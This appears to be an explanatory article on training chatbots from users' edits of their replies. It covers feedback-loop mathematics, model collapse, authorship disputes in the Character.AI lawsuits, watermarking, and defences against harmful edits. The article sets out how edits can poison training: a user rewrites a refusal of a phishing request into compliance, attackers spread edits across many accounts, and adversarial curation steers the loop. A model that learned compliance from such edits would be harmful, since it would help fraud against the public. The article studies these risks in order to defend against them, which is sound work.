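The double bars measure total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two models give to each reply. It is 0 when the models behave identically and 1 when they never write the same reply. π⋆ is the best policy, and γ is the lowest probability that one edit produces the ideal reply. Mathematicians call this a contraction because editing always shrinks the distance by at least the fraction γ.

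Misra and colleagues use the lemma to analyze a single round of training. To apply it repeatedly, suppose the company uses SFT every time, each new model imitates the edited replies perfectly, and users' habits never change. If γ is 0.2 and the gap starts at 0.5, the gap is at most 0.4 after one round and 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.05, after ten. If users edit less thoroughly and γ is 0.05, the gap could still be 0.30 after ten rounds and could take 45 rounds to fall to 0.05.

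In a made-up example, a model writes a short email 30 percent of the time and a stiff one otherwise. Users turn 20 percent of the stiff emails into short ones and 5 percent of the short emails into stiff ones. After one round, 42.5 percent are short, and over many rounds the share approaches 80 percent. At that point users change 4 percent of all emails in each direction, so the edits cancel out and the mix stops changing. Most replies in that final mix are ones that users leave alone.

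That end point is safe only if users' edits favor safety. Suppose that in each round users turn 4 percent of refusals of a dangerous request into compliance, and 1 percent of compliant answers into refusals. Edits toward compliance are then four times as likely as the reverse, as with the emails, so compliance again approaches 80 percent, though slowly because the edits are rare. A model that starts out complying 5 percent of the time complies 9 percent of the time after one round, 35 percent after ten, and 74 percent after fifty. At five hours a round, fifty rounds would take less than eleven days.

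The assumptions behind these figures don't hold in practice. If nobody notices that a draft contains a made-up dose, no edit produces the ideal reply, so γ is 0 for that prompt and the lemma doesn't guarantee any progress. The lemma also relies on the balance equation, which real edits are unlikely to satisfy. Applying the lemma over several rounds requires people to keep editing in the same way even as the drafts change, and each model to learn the edited replies exactly. No company has enough edits for exact learning, and the resulting errors can build up from one round to the next.

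### When a model trains on its own output

If users left every draft unedited and the company trained on them anyway, each model would learn from its predecessor's output. This can cause model collapse, a problem that Shumailov and colleagues brought to wide attention in 2024. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that repeated training on unfiltered output made the models' output drift away from the original data and lose variety.

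Rare content disappears first. Suppose a model mentions an unusual drug interaction in one reply out of 1,000, and the next training set is a random sample of 1,000 replies. The chance that the sample contains no mention of it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent. A model trained from scratch on such a sample could not learn about the interaction, and neither could its successors. Fine-tuning loses less because the model starts with what it learned in earlier training. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes a simple remedy from later research, keeping some of the original human-written data and adding the generated data to it.

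Checking the output can help too. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on only 500 handwritten digits and had it generate more. A separate program selected the most realistic 10 percent of the images of each digit, and the image model trained on those. After 40 rounds, its best score on a measure of difference from real images was 21.2, not far from the 17.6 of a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without the check, the images got much worse. The most effective checking program had been trained on 60,000 real images, so it added information the image model lacked.

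The checker also limits how far the model can improve. In a simplified mathematical version of the loop, Yi and colleagues prove that training can converge on the checker's beliefs, whether or not they are true. If the checker is slightly wrong, the model improves at first, then stops improving or gets worse. A stricter checker makes training converge on the same beliefs faster. In an edit loop the users are the checkers, so a drop in how much they edit over the first few rounds doesn't show that later rounds will help.

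A user's edit can restore something the model left out, such as the missing drug interaction, while this kind of check only accepts or rejects what the model has already written. Besides correcting facts, the clinicians studied by Guo and colleagues turned long paragraphs into lists, moved surgical history to the right section and cut passages irrelevant to their specialty. But selection alone can also be effective. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites studies in which training on a checked subset of generated data worked better than training on all of it, and sometimes better than training on the full human-written dataset.

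### When users choose among a model's outputs

Some image generators show four pictures and let the user pick one to enlarge. One public dataset contains pictures that users of the image generator Midjourney picked in this way, so a model trained on it learns from their choices. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if developers repeat this. Let r(y) be how much users like an output y, and let p₀ be the first model. If users choose from a very large number of candidates each time, the model after t rounds is:

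$$p_t(y)\;\propto\;p_0(y)\,e^{\,t\,r(y)}$$

The symbol ∝ means that the values still need to be scaled to add up to 1. The formula is the earlier one for the best policy, with reward instead of cost and with β equal to 1/t. Each round has the same effect as letting the model move further from its starting point.

The earlier figures for different values of β therefore correspond to different numbers of rounds. For example, compliance with the dangerous request would rise from 5 percent to 11 percent after one round, 83 percent after five and 99.8 percent after ten.

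The same arithmetic applies when a company trains on edit costs and uses each new model as the reference for the next round. If the costs stay the same, five cautious rounds with β = 1 produce the same policy as one aggressive round with β = 0.2. Keeping the first model as the reference prevents this, because the best policy is then the same in every round.

Choosing favorites also reduces variety. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image model on its own pictures, with a program choosing among them in place of users. When the program favored airplanes, the model came to produce almost nothing else. When it favored pictures that an image classifier was confident about, whatever the subject, some subjects still crowded out others. The mix of subjects stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose, when two-thirds of each training set consisted of real images.

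The edit loop with two emails settled on a mixture because users edited in both directions. If every edit turned a stiff email into a short one, the loop would eventually produce only short emails. Edits in one direction help remove spelling mistakes, but they can also erase a formal style that a minority of users want.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to users whose tastes move toward whatever the model produces. When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10 percent of the images to more than 95 percent in 20 rounds, and cats came to dominate in the same way when users initially preferred them. When 90 percent of the images in each training set were real, the mix of subjects stayed close to even in both cases.

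The experiment is weaker evidence about changing tastes than it first appears. The simulated users' preferences moved only 1 percent of the way toward the model's output in each round, so the stable result probably came mostly from their strong initial preference. The theoretical guarantee of stability is also extremely conservative. With the experiment's settings, it applies only if fewer than about one in ten billion training examples come from the model, whereas one in ten did in the experiment.

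The choice of real data can matter as much as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four kinds of image to make up at least 8 percent of the output. All four fell short when half the training set was real images drawn evenly from all ten kinds. Choosing the real images to protect those four kinds met the target with real images making up only a third of the training set.

The two edit loops from the start of this section illustrate what this could mean for edits. The table shows where each loop ends if a fixed share of the training examples for each prompt comes from the first model instead of the edit log.

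| Share from the first model | Writes the short email | Complies with the dangerous request |
|---|---|---|
| First model, before any training | 30% | 5% |
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 65% | 28% |
| 50% | 40% | 9% |

The old data limits the effect of rare edits more than common ones. When it makes up 10 percent of the training data, the emails keep most of their improvement, and compliance with dangerous requests is 28 percent, which is far below 80 percent but still unacceptable. If a company could recognize dangerous requests, it could instead use the old data only for those and let the emails change freely.

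Old data protects less reliably against people who choose outputs maliciously. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an attack on 20 percent of the comparisons between images misdirected the training loop, and adding a limited amount of real data didn't correct it.

### A year of learning from reactions

An unusually long experiment used user reactions to a model's work instead of edits. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small Qwen3 models carry out 30 tasks a day for simulated users. Each night, the model trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successful. The experiment covered 127 runs of up to a year, most of them in a simulated online shop where the model had to find and buy what a user asked for.

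The choice of judge made a large difference. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score on test purchases rose from about 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week, and in a year-long run it was still 61 at the end. When the model judged its own work after hearing the user's reaction, the average score across five year-long runs peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to its starting level by day 14, and ended the year at 5, with three of the runs at 0.

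Kongsilp then trained a separate model to read users' reactions and decide what the shopping model should learn from. One version scored failed attempts as successes when the user was polite. It gave the top score to an attempt after which the user, who had received nothing, wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. In three of the five runs with this judge, the shopping model learned from such failures on the first night, fell to a score between 0 and 3, and never recovered, because a model that has stopped completing purchases produces little except more failures to learn from.

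An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Only 2 to 10 percent of their lessons were failures, so bad lessons don't readily explain the decline. These runs learned from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp didn't test whether that was the cause. The contraction lemma can't describe a decline like this because it assumes the model learns perfectly from every round.

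In a customer-service benchmark, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had changed their booking or order. They often thanked it even when it hadn't, and 80 percent of the lessons the judge accepted were failures of this kind. The larger model's success rate across all test tasks fell from 23 to 4 percent. Reading the reactions more carefully couldn't have fixed this, because the customers' thanks were sincere.

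Across 97 of the shopping runs, the share of failures among a run's lessons correlated at −0.81 with its score on day 14. Kongsilp notes that this is partly circular, since a model that has collapsed can only supply failures. The first night gives better evidence, because every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a separate judge of reactions, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

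These collapses may be more sudden than any a large commercial model would undergo, because a single failure could make up most of a night's training. In the shop, almost all the model learned was to complete a purchase. With the true outcome as judge, the share of test tasks on which it bought something rose from 19 to 99 percent, but the products were no better suited to the requests. Training with this judge also followed a slightly different procedure from the others, which may explain part of its advantage.

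Edits would have avoided some of these problems, because a user who corrects a failed attempt gives the model a better one to learn from. But a user who politely gives up leaves the draft unedited, and training that treats unedited drafts as good would count it as a success. Users also can't correct failures they can't see, such as a booking that the model never changed.

### Who supplies the next round of edits

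The contraction lemma treats all users as one fixed source of edits, but users differ in how much they edit. If 10 percent of users edit ten replies a week and everyone else edits one, the first group supplies 53 percent of the edits. Unless the company adjusts for this, the loop moves toward the tastes of the people who edit most. People who ignore the drafts supply no edits at all, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that ignoring drafts was common among clinicians in real trials.

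The group of users can also change from one round to the next. Suppose 60 percent of users like short replies and edit 10 percent of them, while 40 percent want more detail and edit half. Overall, users edit 26 percent of replies. If a fifth of the remaining users who want detail leave in each round and nobody replaces them, they make up only 18 percent of users after five rounds. The overall editing rate has fallen to 17 percent, although the model hasn't improved for anyone. The next training set also contains fewer requests for detail, so it does even less to train the model to provide it.

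This example is made up, and there seems to be no published measurement of how an edit loop changes when dissatisfied users leave. Ferbach and colleagues warn that the result of repeated selection depends heavily on who does the selecting. Their example is an image dataset whose raters, according to its own documentation, were mostly from Western, educated and wealthy backgrounds.

Even people who stay and edit regularly may not write what they would have written without a draft, because people tend to stay close to the starting point they are given. This tendency is called anchoring. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86 percent of its words on average. Anchoring could explain this, but so could clinicians keeping the good drafts and discarding the rest.

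Controlled studies give better evidence that models influence what people write. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes one by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote more similar essays when they used a chat model. In another, by Doshi and Hauser, ideas from a model made individual stories better but more alike. People may also use a second model to edit the first one's draft. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that different models all revised people's essays in the same direction, away from the changes people would have made. An edit log would record such a revision as the user's own writing, though training the next model on it might add little new information.

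In an edit loop, anchoring can make a company count the same evidence twice. If Sam leaves "I hope you are well" in a draft out of habit, the company may infer that Sam likes the phrase. The next model uses it more often, people come to see it as normal, and even fewer delete it.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied this kind of double counting with a mathematical model in which an AI system and its users learn a fact from each other. The users don't realize that the system's opinion is partly their own coming back to them. Let n be the number of users, λ₁ how much weight the system gives to each user's opinion, and λ₂ how much weight each user gives to the system's. The group becomes confident in a false belief if:

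$$n\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. In practice, people check facts elsewhere and may give less weight to an opinion drawn from a larger group, so the threshold doesn't apply directly to real products. The study also found that in public chatbot conversations, the variety of ideas in users' messages sometimes fell abruptly after the release of a new GPT model and stayed lower, but in other cases rose. The drops are consistent with a feedback loop, but new releases also change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for.

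If users' tastes move toward the drafts, users can stop editing before the model reaches what they originally wanted. In the earlier example, the model writes short emails 30 percent of the time for users who want them 80 percent of the time. If each round moves the model 20 percent of the way toward the users and the users 10 percent of the way toward the model, they meet at about 63 percent. The log would look the same as if the model had learned what users originally wanted. To tell the difference, the company would have to ask some randomly chosen users to write without a draft and compare the results.

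## Who wrote the harmful message, the model or the user?

When Sam rewrites the model's email to Priya, the application still shows it as the model's message. Usually nobody needs to know which words were Sam's, but if a conversation harms someone, a court may have to decide whether the harmful words came from the company's product or from the user. A company that can't tell the two apart may also train its next model to write what a user typed.

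### The Character.AI cases

Character.AI lets people chat with characters played by a language model. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used it for about ten months before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024) alleges that the characters had sexual conversations with Sewell, kept bringing up suicide after he raised it, and left him dependent on the service.

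Jerry Ruoti, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, responded that Sewell had rewritten a number of the characters' replies "to make them explicit" and that the most graphic replies were the user's, according to CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*. His claim covers only explicit replies, while Garcia's case also relied on replies about suicide and on the product's design.

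In the complaint, Garcia had already acknowledged that the word "edited" appeared under some of the replies in Sewell's chats. The family could see only the edited versions of those replies, so they could not tell whether the originals had been more or less harmful. They argued that the company had, or should have had, records that would show this. Garcia also stated that, as far as she knew, the replies reproduced in the complaint were unedited unless they carried the label.

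The complaint also argues that the opening greeting is the only text a user can write for a character, and that everything else is the company's own content. That can't be true of a reply that a user has rewritten.

The parents of two young users in Texas sued later in 2024. Their lawyers told NPR that nobody had edited the chat logs cited in that suit, Michigan Public reported. If they were right, the company couldn't have pointed to user edits, as it did with Garcia's logs.

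Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the case had formally ended by October, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). No jury compared the original replies with the edited ones, so the case didn't establish who wrote the disputed messages. The settlement also left open whether the company was liable for Sewell's death and whether it had trained its models on his chats.

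### Why a label isn't enough

An "edited" label shows that someone changed a message, but it looks the same whether the user fixed a comma or replaced every word. It also doesn't show whether the edit made the message more or less harmful. If a user made a cruel reply kinder, the visible text would make the product look safer than it was.

Showing both versions would help a great deal, but comparing them still doesn't settle authorship. Sam's edited email has 19 words, and 11 of them appear in the same order in the model's draft, so a simple comparison would credit the model with most of the email. But 10 of those 11 words, including "Thursday's budget meeting" and "I have a dentist appointment," were in the prompt Sam typed, and the model contributed only "could."

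The same problem arises in harmful conversations, where two replies would carry the same label even if the idea came from the user in one and from the model in the other. A user may ask for a certain kind of reply and then change one word, in which case the model wrote nearly all the text but the user supplied the idea. In another conversation, the model may introduce the idea and the user may only make it more explicit.

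Character.AI labeled greetings more clearly. According to the complaint, when a user writes a character's greeting, the interface shows that user's name beside it, with a note that the system did not generate the text. The interface could similarly credit the user for each changed passage in an edited reply and link to the original. This would also help users, who may not remember months later which lines they wrote.

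Even a perfect credit would identify only an account. Somebody else may have been using Sam's computer.

### Replies that follow an edit

Suppose Sam replaces the model's calm email to Lee with an accusation of sabotage, then asks the model for a note to the whole team. The model treats the accusation as its own earlier message and repeats it in the note. The model wrote the whole note, and a label on the edited email wouldn't appear on it. But without Sam's edit, the model might never have made the accusation.

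The effect of the edit is measurable if the company still has the original reply and the model that was in use. Let x be Sam's first prompt, y the calm draft, y' the accusation, u the request for a team note, and w the note the model wrote. The company can compute:

$$\frac{\pi(w\mid x,y',u)}{\pi(w\mid x,y,u)}$$

A ratio near 1 means the edit barely changed how likely the note was. A ratio of 1,000 means the edit made this exact note 1,000 times as likely. The model could have made the same accusation in other words, so a fairer test is to generate many notes from each version of the conversation and count how many accuse Lee.

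Suppose a model accuses Lee in 80 of 100 notes after the edited email and in 5 of 100 after the original. Suppose also that a more careful model, given the edited email, accuses Lee in only 10 of 100 notes and otherwise asks Sam for evidence. Undoing the edit would have prevented 94 percent of the accusations, and using the more careful model would have prevented 88 percent. These figures add up to far more than 100 percent because most of the accusations required both the edit and the less careful model.

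Responsibility for later replies is therefore shared between the user and the company, and no calculation can determine each one's share. The test can measure how much each one's choices changed the outcome, but a court or a company would still have to decide what it was reasonable to expect of each. It would presumably expect less of a 14-year-old than of the company that designed the product.

An edit's influence can also fade or grow over a long conversation. An early edit may hardly affect the hundredth reply if Sam soon changes the subject. But if the model keeps returning to the accusation unprompted, its own later messages become part of the input, and it becomes harder to attribute the conversation to the edit alone.

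### Logs and signed transcripts

The best evidence of authorship is a server log that records the model's original reply, every edited version, the time of each change and the model version. Character.AI's statement about Sewell's chats suggests that the company had some such record, since Ruoti said the finding came from an investigation. Sewell's family had to prove their case, but their only evidence of who wrote the messages was the label.

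A company that trains on edits with DPO needs both the original reply and the edited one for training. A company that uses SFT could delete the original without affecting training, but it would lose the best evidence of what its model wrote.

A log also requires trust in the company that keeps it, which may be the defendant. Signed transcripts would reduce this problem. A cryptographic hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a one-letter change produces a completely different one. For the k-th entry in a conversation, the company could compute:

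$$h_k=H(h_{k-1},\,a_k,\,m_k)$$

Here m_k is the text, a_k records whether the model or the user wrote it, and h_{k−1} is the fingerprint of the previous entry. The company signs h_k with a secret key and gives the user a copy of the signed fingerprint. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the company can sign a fingerprint.

If a user edits a reply, the system keeps the original and adds the edited version as a new entry by the user. The model's next reply gets a fingerprint that depends on both. The user could not later pass off the edited text as the model's. The company also could not replace a harmful original with a milder one, because the user's signed copy would no longer match the company's version.

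The signature doesn't prove that the company filled in a_k correctly. It also makes private conversations harder to deny, because anyone who stole or bought a signed transcript could prove that the embarrassing parts were genuine. A company could limit this risk by keeping the signatures sealed unless the user or a court asked for them.

### Watermarks and words a user inserts

Often only the text survives, for example in a screenshot or a copied message. A watermark might then help to identify the model's writing. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) introduced a method in which the software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green token. Readers don't notice, but someone who knows the rule can count the green tokens.

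If half the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary human text should be about half green. For a passage of T tokens, of which G are green, the detection score is:

$$S=\frac{G-0.5\,T}{0.5\sqrt{T}}$$

Suppose the watermarked model picks green tokens 75 percent of the time. A 200-token passage then has about 150 green tokens and a score of 50/7.07, or 7.1. With a threshold of 4, the detector would wrongly credit only about 3 in 100,000 human-written passages to the model.

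Now suppose a user replaces some of the tokens with others that are green half the time. The table shows the average score, ignoring each replacement's small effect on the next token.

| Share of the 200 tokens replaced | Score | Credited to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | Yes |
| 10% | 6.4 | Yes |
| 25% | 5.3 | Yes |
| 40% | 4.2 | Yes |
| 50% | 3.5 | No |

This robustness is useful against someone who changes a few words to hide that a model wrote an essay, but it is a serious weakness when a chat is disputed. If a user adds one abusive sentence to a long, polite reply, the detector still attributes the whole message to the model. Changing a single word could reverse the meaning and would still leave the score at about 6.8 or higher.

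In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed for several watermarking methods that the same property that makes a watermark hard to remove also lets people pass off their own edits as the model's output. Small changes could make a watermarked text false or toxic while the detector still attributed it to the model.

A stricter threshold doesn't solve this. At 6.5, the detector would usually reject the passage if 10 percent of its tokens were replaced. But it would still accept the passage if a single word were changed, and it would miss nearly a quarter of unedited passages, because the number of green tokens varies by chance. The detector can't pick out the user's words either, because a quarter of the model's tokens are red and about half of the user's are green.

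Short messages are even harder to attribute. With 75 percent green tokens, the average score is 0.5√T, so a passage needs at least 64 tokens for the average to reach 4. Many chat messages are much shorter. Combining several messages would raise the score, but it would show only that the model wrote much of the conversation, which people rarely dispute.

Later methods try to distinguish unchanged text from altered text. *Bileve*, by Zhou and colleagues (2024), combines a signature that breaks when someone changes the text and a coarser signal that can survive edits. If only the coarser signal remains, the text probably came from the model but has since changed. That result describes an edited reply better than a simple yes or no. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning*, by An and colleagues (2025), presents a watermark designed to survive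 rewording but weaken when the meaning changes. This watermark might survive Sam's friendlier greeting, but an added accusation should weaken it. Neither method can recover the original wording.

Other detectors look for typical features of AI writing and don't need a watermark. In *EditLens*, Thai and colleagues (2025) trained one to estimate how heavily an AI has edited a text. They focused mainly on text written by a person and revised by a model, while in a user-edited reply the roles are reversed. Even an accurate estimate that a message is 70 percent AI-written wouldn't show whether the model or the user wrote the harmful sentence.

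None of these methods detects how an edit affects later replies, either. The model's note accusing Lee would carry a perfect watermark, because the model wrote it. Only the log would show that Sam had introduced the accusation.

### What courts have decided

In the main ruling, in May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. She treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in the chats. Manufacturers can be liable for defective products, so this allowed much of the case to continue.

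Under this distinction, who wrote a particular reply hardly matters for some claims, such as those alleging a failure to check users' ages or to limit how long children use the app. The edit feature is also part of the design, so a plaintiff could argue that a company should foresee teenagers rewriting replies and should apply the same safety checks to their edits as to the model's own text. The company could answer that the harm came from the user's deliberate act, or that the user shares the fault. The ruling didn't settle this dispute.

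Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims because its users had a right to receive the characters' words. Conway agreed that the company could raise its users' rights, but she was not prepared at that early stage to hold that the model's output was speech. She left room to revisit the question, but the case settled before she did.

Text that a user types into a model's reply is easier to classify as speech than text the model generates, because a person chose the words. But this doesn't necessarily help the company, because a right to write something is different from a right to have a product continue the conversation from there. A court that protected the user's sentence might still have to decide whether the model's next reply was speech.

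A second defense comes from Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for content that others provide. Garcia argued that it didn't apply because Character.AI created the content itself. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content, which fits a chatbot's replies fairly well. A company would have a stronger claim to protection for a reply the user had fully rewritten than for the model's later replies. Conway's ruling did not decide whether Section 230 applied either.

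No court appears to have ruled on who is responsible for words that a user wrote into a chatbot's reply. Conway's decision is an early ruling by one trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow it.

### From private chats to training data

A company that had trained on the disputed messages would be attributing them to the user in court despite having taught its model that they were good examples of the model's own replies. There is no public evidence that Character.AI trained on edited replies in this way, but Garcia made broader allegations about its training.

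According to Garcia's complaint, Character.AI marketed its service to children partly to obtain their data, which it considered valuable and hard to get, and then trained its system on their chats. Garcia wanted to stop any further use of Sewell's data. She also described a "closed-loop strategy," in which the company trained its own model, used it to run the characters and fed the resulting data back into training. She alleged that by October 2024 the company had switched to further training of open models such as Meta's Llama.

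The court never tested these allegations, but some of them match the company's own account. Jones reports that the company disclosed that it trains on users' interactions and that this data may contain personal information. It is not known whether the company used Sewell's chats. Kentucky's attorney general has separately alleged that the company used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this.

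If an edited reply entered such a loop without its label, a later model could produce similar text for someone who had never edited anything. A log of the new conversation would correctly show the model as the author. Finding the edit that led to the text would require tracing the learned behavior back to particular training examples, which is a separate and harder problem.

### The bankruptcy sale

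Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive cited legal costs, trouble becoming profitable and investors' worries about the lawsuits, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*. The company's chat records and models then became assets to sell.

On December 2, Character.ai chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm created only weeks earlier, as the winning bidder for its app, brand and models. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the total value at more than $32 million. Disney won a separate license to some of the technology, but the license does not cover users' chats.

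The sale was not final as of December 5, 2026. The bankruptcy court in Delaware has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month if the judge approves it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), citing a statement by North Carolina's attorney general, reports that the court has also ordered a review by an independent privacy expert, covering chat data and "AI-related assets."

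The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says that chat histories will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts. It denies that the deal is a sale to a data buyer and says the deal excludes the accounts of users under 18 and their data. This is a major change from the version that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed in November, which covered more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million registered to minors.

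The exclusion may still leave gaps. Someone who used the service at 15 and is now 18 may have an adult account full of conversations they had as a child. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) quotes the attorneys general's filing, which had asked for protection of chats "created when they were minors." That category is broader than accounts that belong to minors today. The exclusion also depends on the company knowing its users' ages.

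It also doesn't clearly cover what the models have already learned. The buyer gets the models, and withholding a child's chats doesn't remove their influence from the weights. The states asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data, citing as precedents two Federal Trade Commission orders that Jones describes. One required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built with children's data, and the other required the photo service Everalbum to destroy models built with biometric data from users' photos. Rijo (2026) reports in *What the therapist bot heard* that the Consumer Federation of America also argued, in a letter to the judge, that users' chats were built into Character.AI's models.

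It is unclear whether the buyer may train on the chats it receives. Hong found that the earlier $10 million agreement didn't limit how the buyer could use or transfer the data after the sale. The December announcement includes a promise to maintain the company's privacy standards but doesn't mention training. Character.AI itself trained on users' interactions, so even a buyer that kept all the old rules might be free to do the same. When the court approves the sale, it could forbid training on the chats or require users' consent.

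The announcement also doesn't mention edited replies. The app marks them on the screen, but the transferred records might include only the final version, without the mark or the original text. According to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. Those records might show whether the company had separated edited replies from the model's own.

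A responsible buyer that received the original replies and the marks showing which ones were edited could leave the edited replies out of training or study them as edits. Otherwise, it would have millions of messages labeled as the model's and no reliable way to find the ones that users had rewritten. A family in a future lawsuit would face the same problem as Garcia, except that the new owner might not have the originals either.

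## How can developers find harmful edits and still learn from the rest?

Developers can look for harmful edits before training, limit what the model learns from edits during training, and test or undo the result afterward. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from votes, labels and chat messages. Per-user learning is the only one researchers have tried on edits themselves, and they didn't measure safety.

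Suppose a user named Robin asks a chatbot for a fake text message from a bank that tricks people into revealing their passwords. The model replies, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Robin changes this to "Sure, here's a message you can send" and continues the conversation. The same log contains the nurse's edit described earlier, which replaced a mistaken refusal with the correct dose of a painkiller. The developer wants to filter out Robin's edit and keep the nurse's.

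The table lists the main measures in the order an edit meets them.

| Measure | Closest test so far |
|---|---|
| Records of the original, the edit and the editor | No direct test |
| Safety screening | Real users' complaints, planted harmful examples |
| Limits on each user's weight | Real users' follow-up messages |
| Detection of bad-faith users | Simulated labels, real chat messages |
| Separate data for style and safety | Other fine-tuning data |
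| Per-user settings or memory | Simulated edits, edits by a few dozen people |
| Release tests and comparisons | AI-written preference pairs |
| Rollback | A product update trained partly on votes |
| Data attribution | Planted examples, AI-written pairs, paid labels |

### Keeping the original

The server log that helps establish who wrote a message can also help developers separate harmful edits from the rest. For training, developers should add a code for the user's account and a list of the training sets that included each edit. They also need the original replies to search the log for refusals that were changed into agreement.

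To trace a behavior later, developers need more than the finished model and the edits. According to Ai2, the research institute that makes the open OLMo models, researchers also needed the training recipe and copies of the model saved between training stages to find out what a preference dataset had taught OLMo. The main drawback of such records is the loss of privacy, since they link sensitive conversations to accounts for as long as the company keeps them. Records don't stop Robin's edit, but most of the later measures depend on them.

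### Screening the text

Many companies already use guard models, which are classifiers that label text as harmful or safe. A guard model that is given only the edited reply would label Robin's edit as safe, because "Sure, here's a message you can send" is harmless by itself. The guard model has to be given the request, the original reply and the edited reply, and then classify whether the original refusal was right.

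*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar check on complaints from real users. The researchers took public chatbot conversations, had a language model rate how satisfied each user's next message sounded, and trained a reward model on the ratings. Some users had complained about correct refusals, so the researchers had the language model look for these cases and fix the ratings. It changed only 572 of about 186,000 records, or 0.3 percent.

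The table shows how often the smaller of their two reward models gave the better reply a higher score.

| | With the check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, where refusing is better | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Safe request, where answering is better | 72.0% | 97.0% |

The check raised the average of the two rows from 63 to 81 percent, a very large effect for so few records. But it made the reward model much worse at recognizing when a request deserves an answer, the problem the nurse faced. The figures also seem sensitive to small changes in the data. Leaving out a different cleaning step, unrelated to refusals, lowered the first figure from 90.4 to 68.3 percent.

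A check like this should catch Robin's edit because the request is plainly fraudulent, but it could have missed the edit if Robin had asked for "a friendly reminder from the bank to confirm your details." A few hundred disputed refusals are also few enough for people to review. Human review would give the nurse's edit a better chance of being accepted than an automatic rule that sides with the refusal.

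### Limiting one person's influence

The simplest limit is a cap on how many of one user's edits can enter a training set. A company can also keep all the edits and reduce their weight. If a user made n edits and the cap is five, each edit gets a weight of:

$$w=\min\left(1,\frac{5}{n}\right)$$

If developers use at most five edits from each account, someone with 100 edits counts as much as someone with five. The attacker who needed 12,500 edits in an earlier example would then need 2,500 accounts instead of 46.

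A cap discards work from the people who edit most, some of whom may be experts. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that this loss is acceptable if the product has many users. They built two training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many distinct users as the other, and the reward model trained on more users consistently did better. They tested follow-up messages, but they suggest the result arose because varied users give more robust feedback, and that should apply to edits too.

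Limits also matter for users who aren't malicious. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that standard preference training can reward people for misreporting what they want. Someone who wants slightly shorter emails might cut every draft to one line to try to move the model further. The paper proposes a way to combine people's feedback that limits how much they gain from misreporting, without paying them to be truthful.

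Robin's edit passes any cap, because Robin made only one. A cap is equally useless if 240 people each replace one refusal.

### Finding users who act in bad faith

Ju, Xu and colleagues studied this problem at Meta before ChatGPT existed, in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They wanted to train a classifier to recognize unsafe messages, using labels from members of the public, some of whom were trolls. Their main experiment used real messages and simulated trolls, who made up half the users.

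Their most successful method divided the data into parts, trained a classifier on all but one, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. It first removed everything from users who disagreed with the classifier too often, then removed individual examples from the remaining users when the label and the prediction didn't match.

The table shows the final classifier's error rate with two kinds of troll. The first kind mislabeled 80 percent of their messages. The second submitted only unsafe messages written to be hard to recognize, and labeled them all safe.

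| Method | Trolls who mislabel most messages | Trolls who submit only unsafe messages |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 31% | 21% |
| Judge each example alone | 19% | 31% |
| Judge users, then examples | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all troll data perfectly | 8% | 5% |

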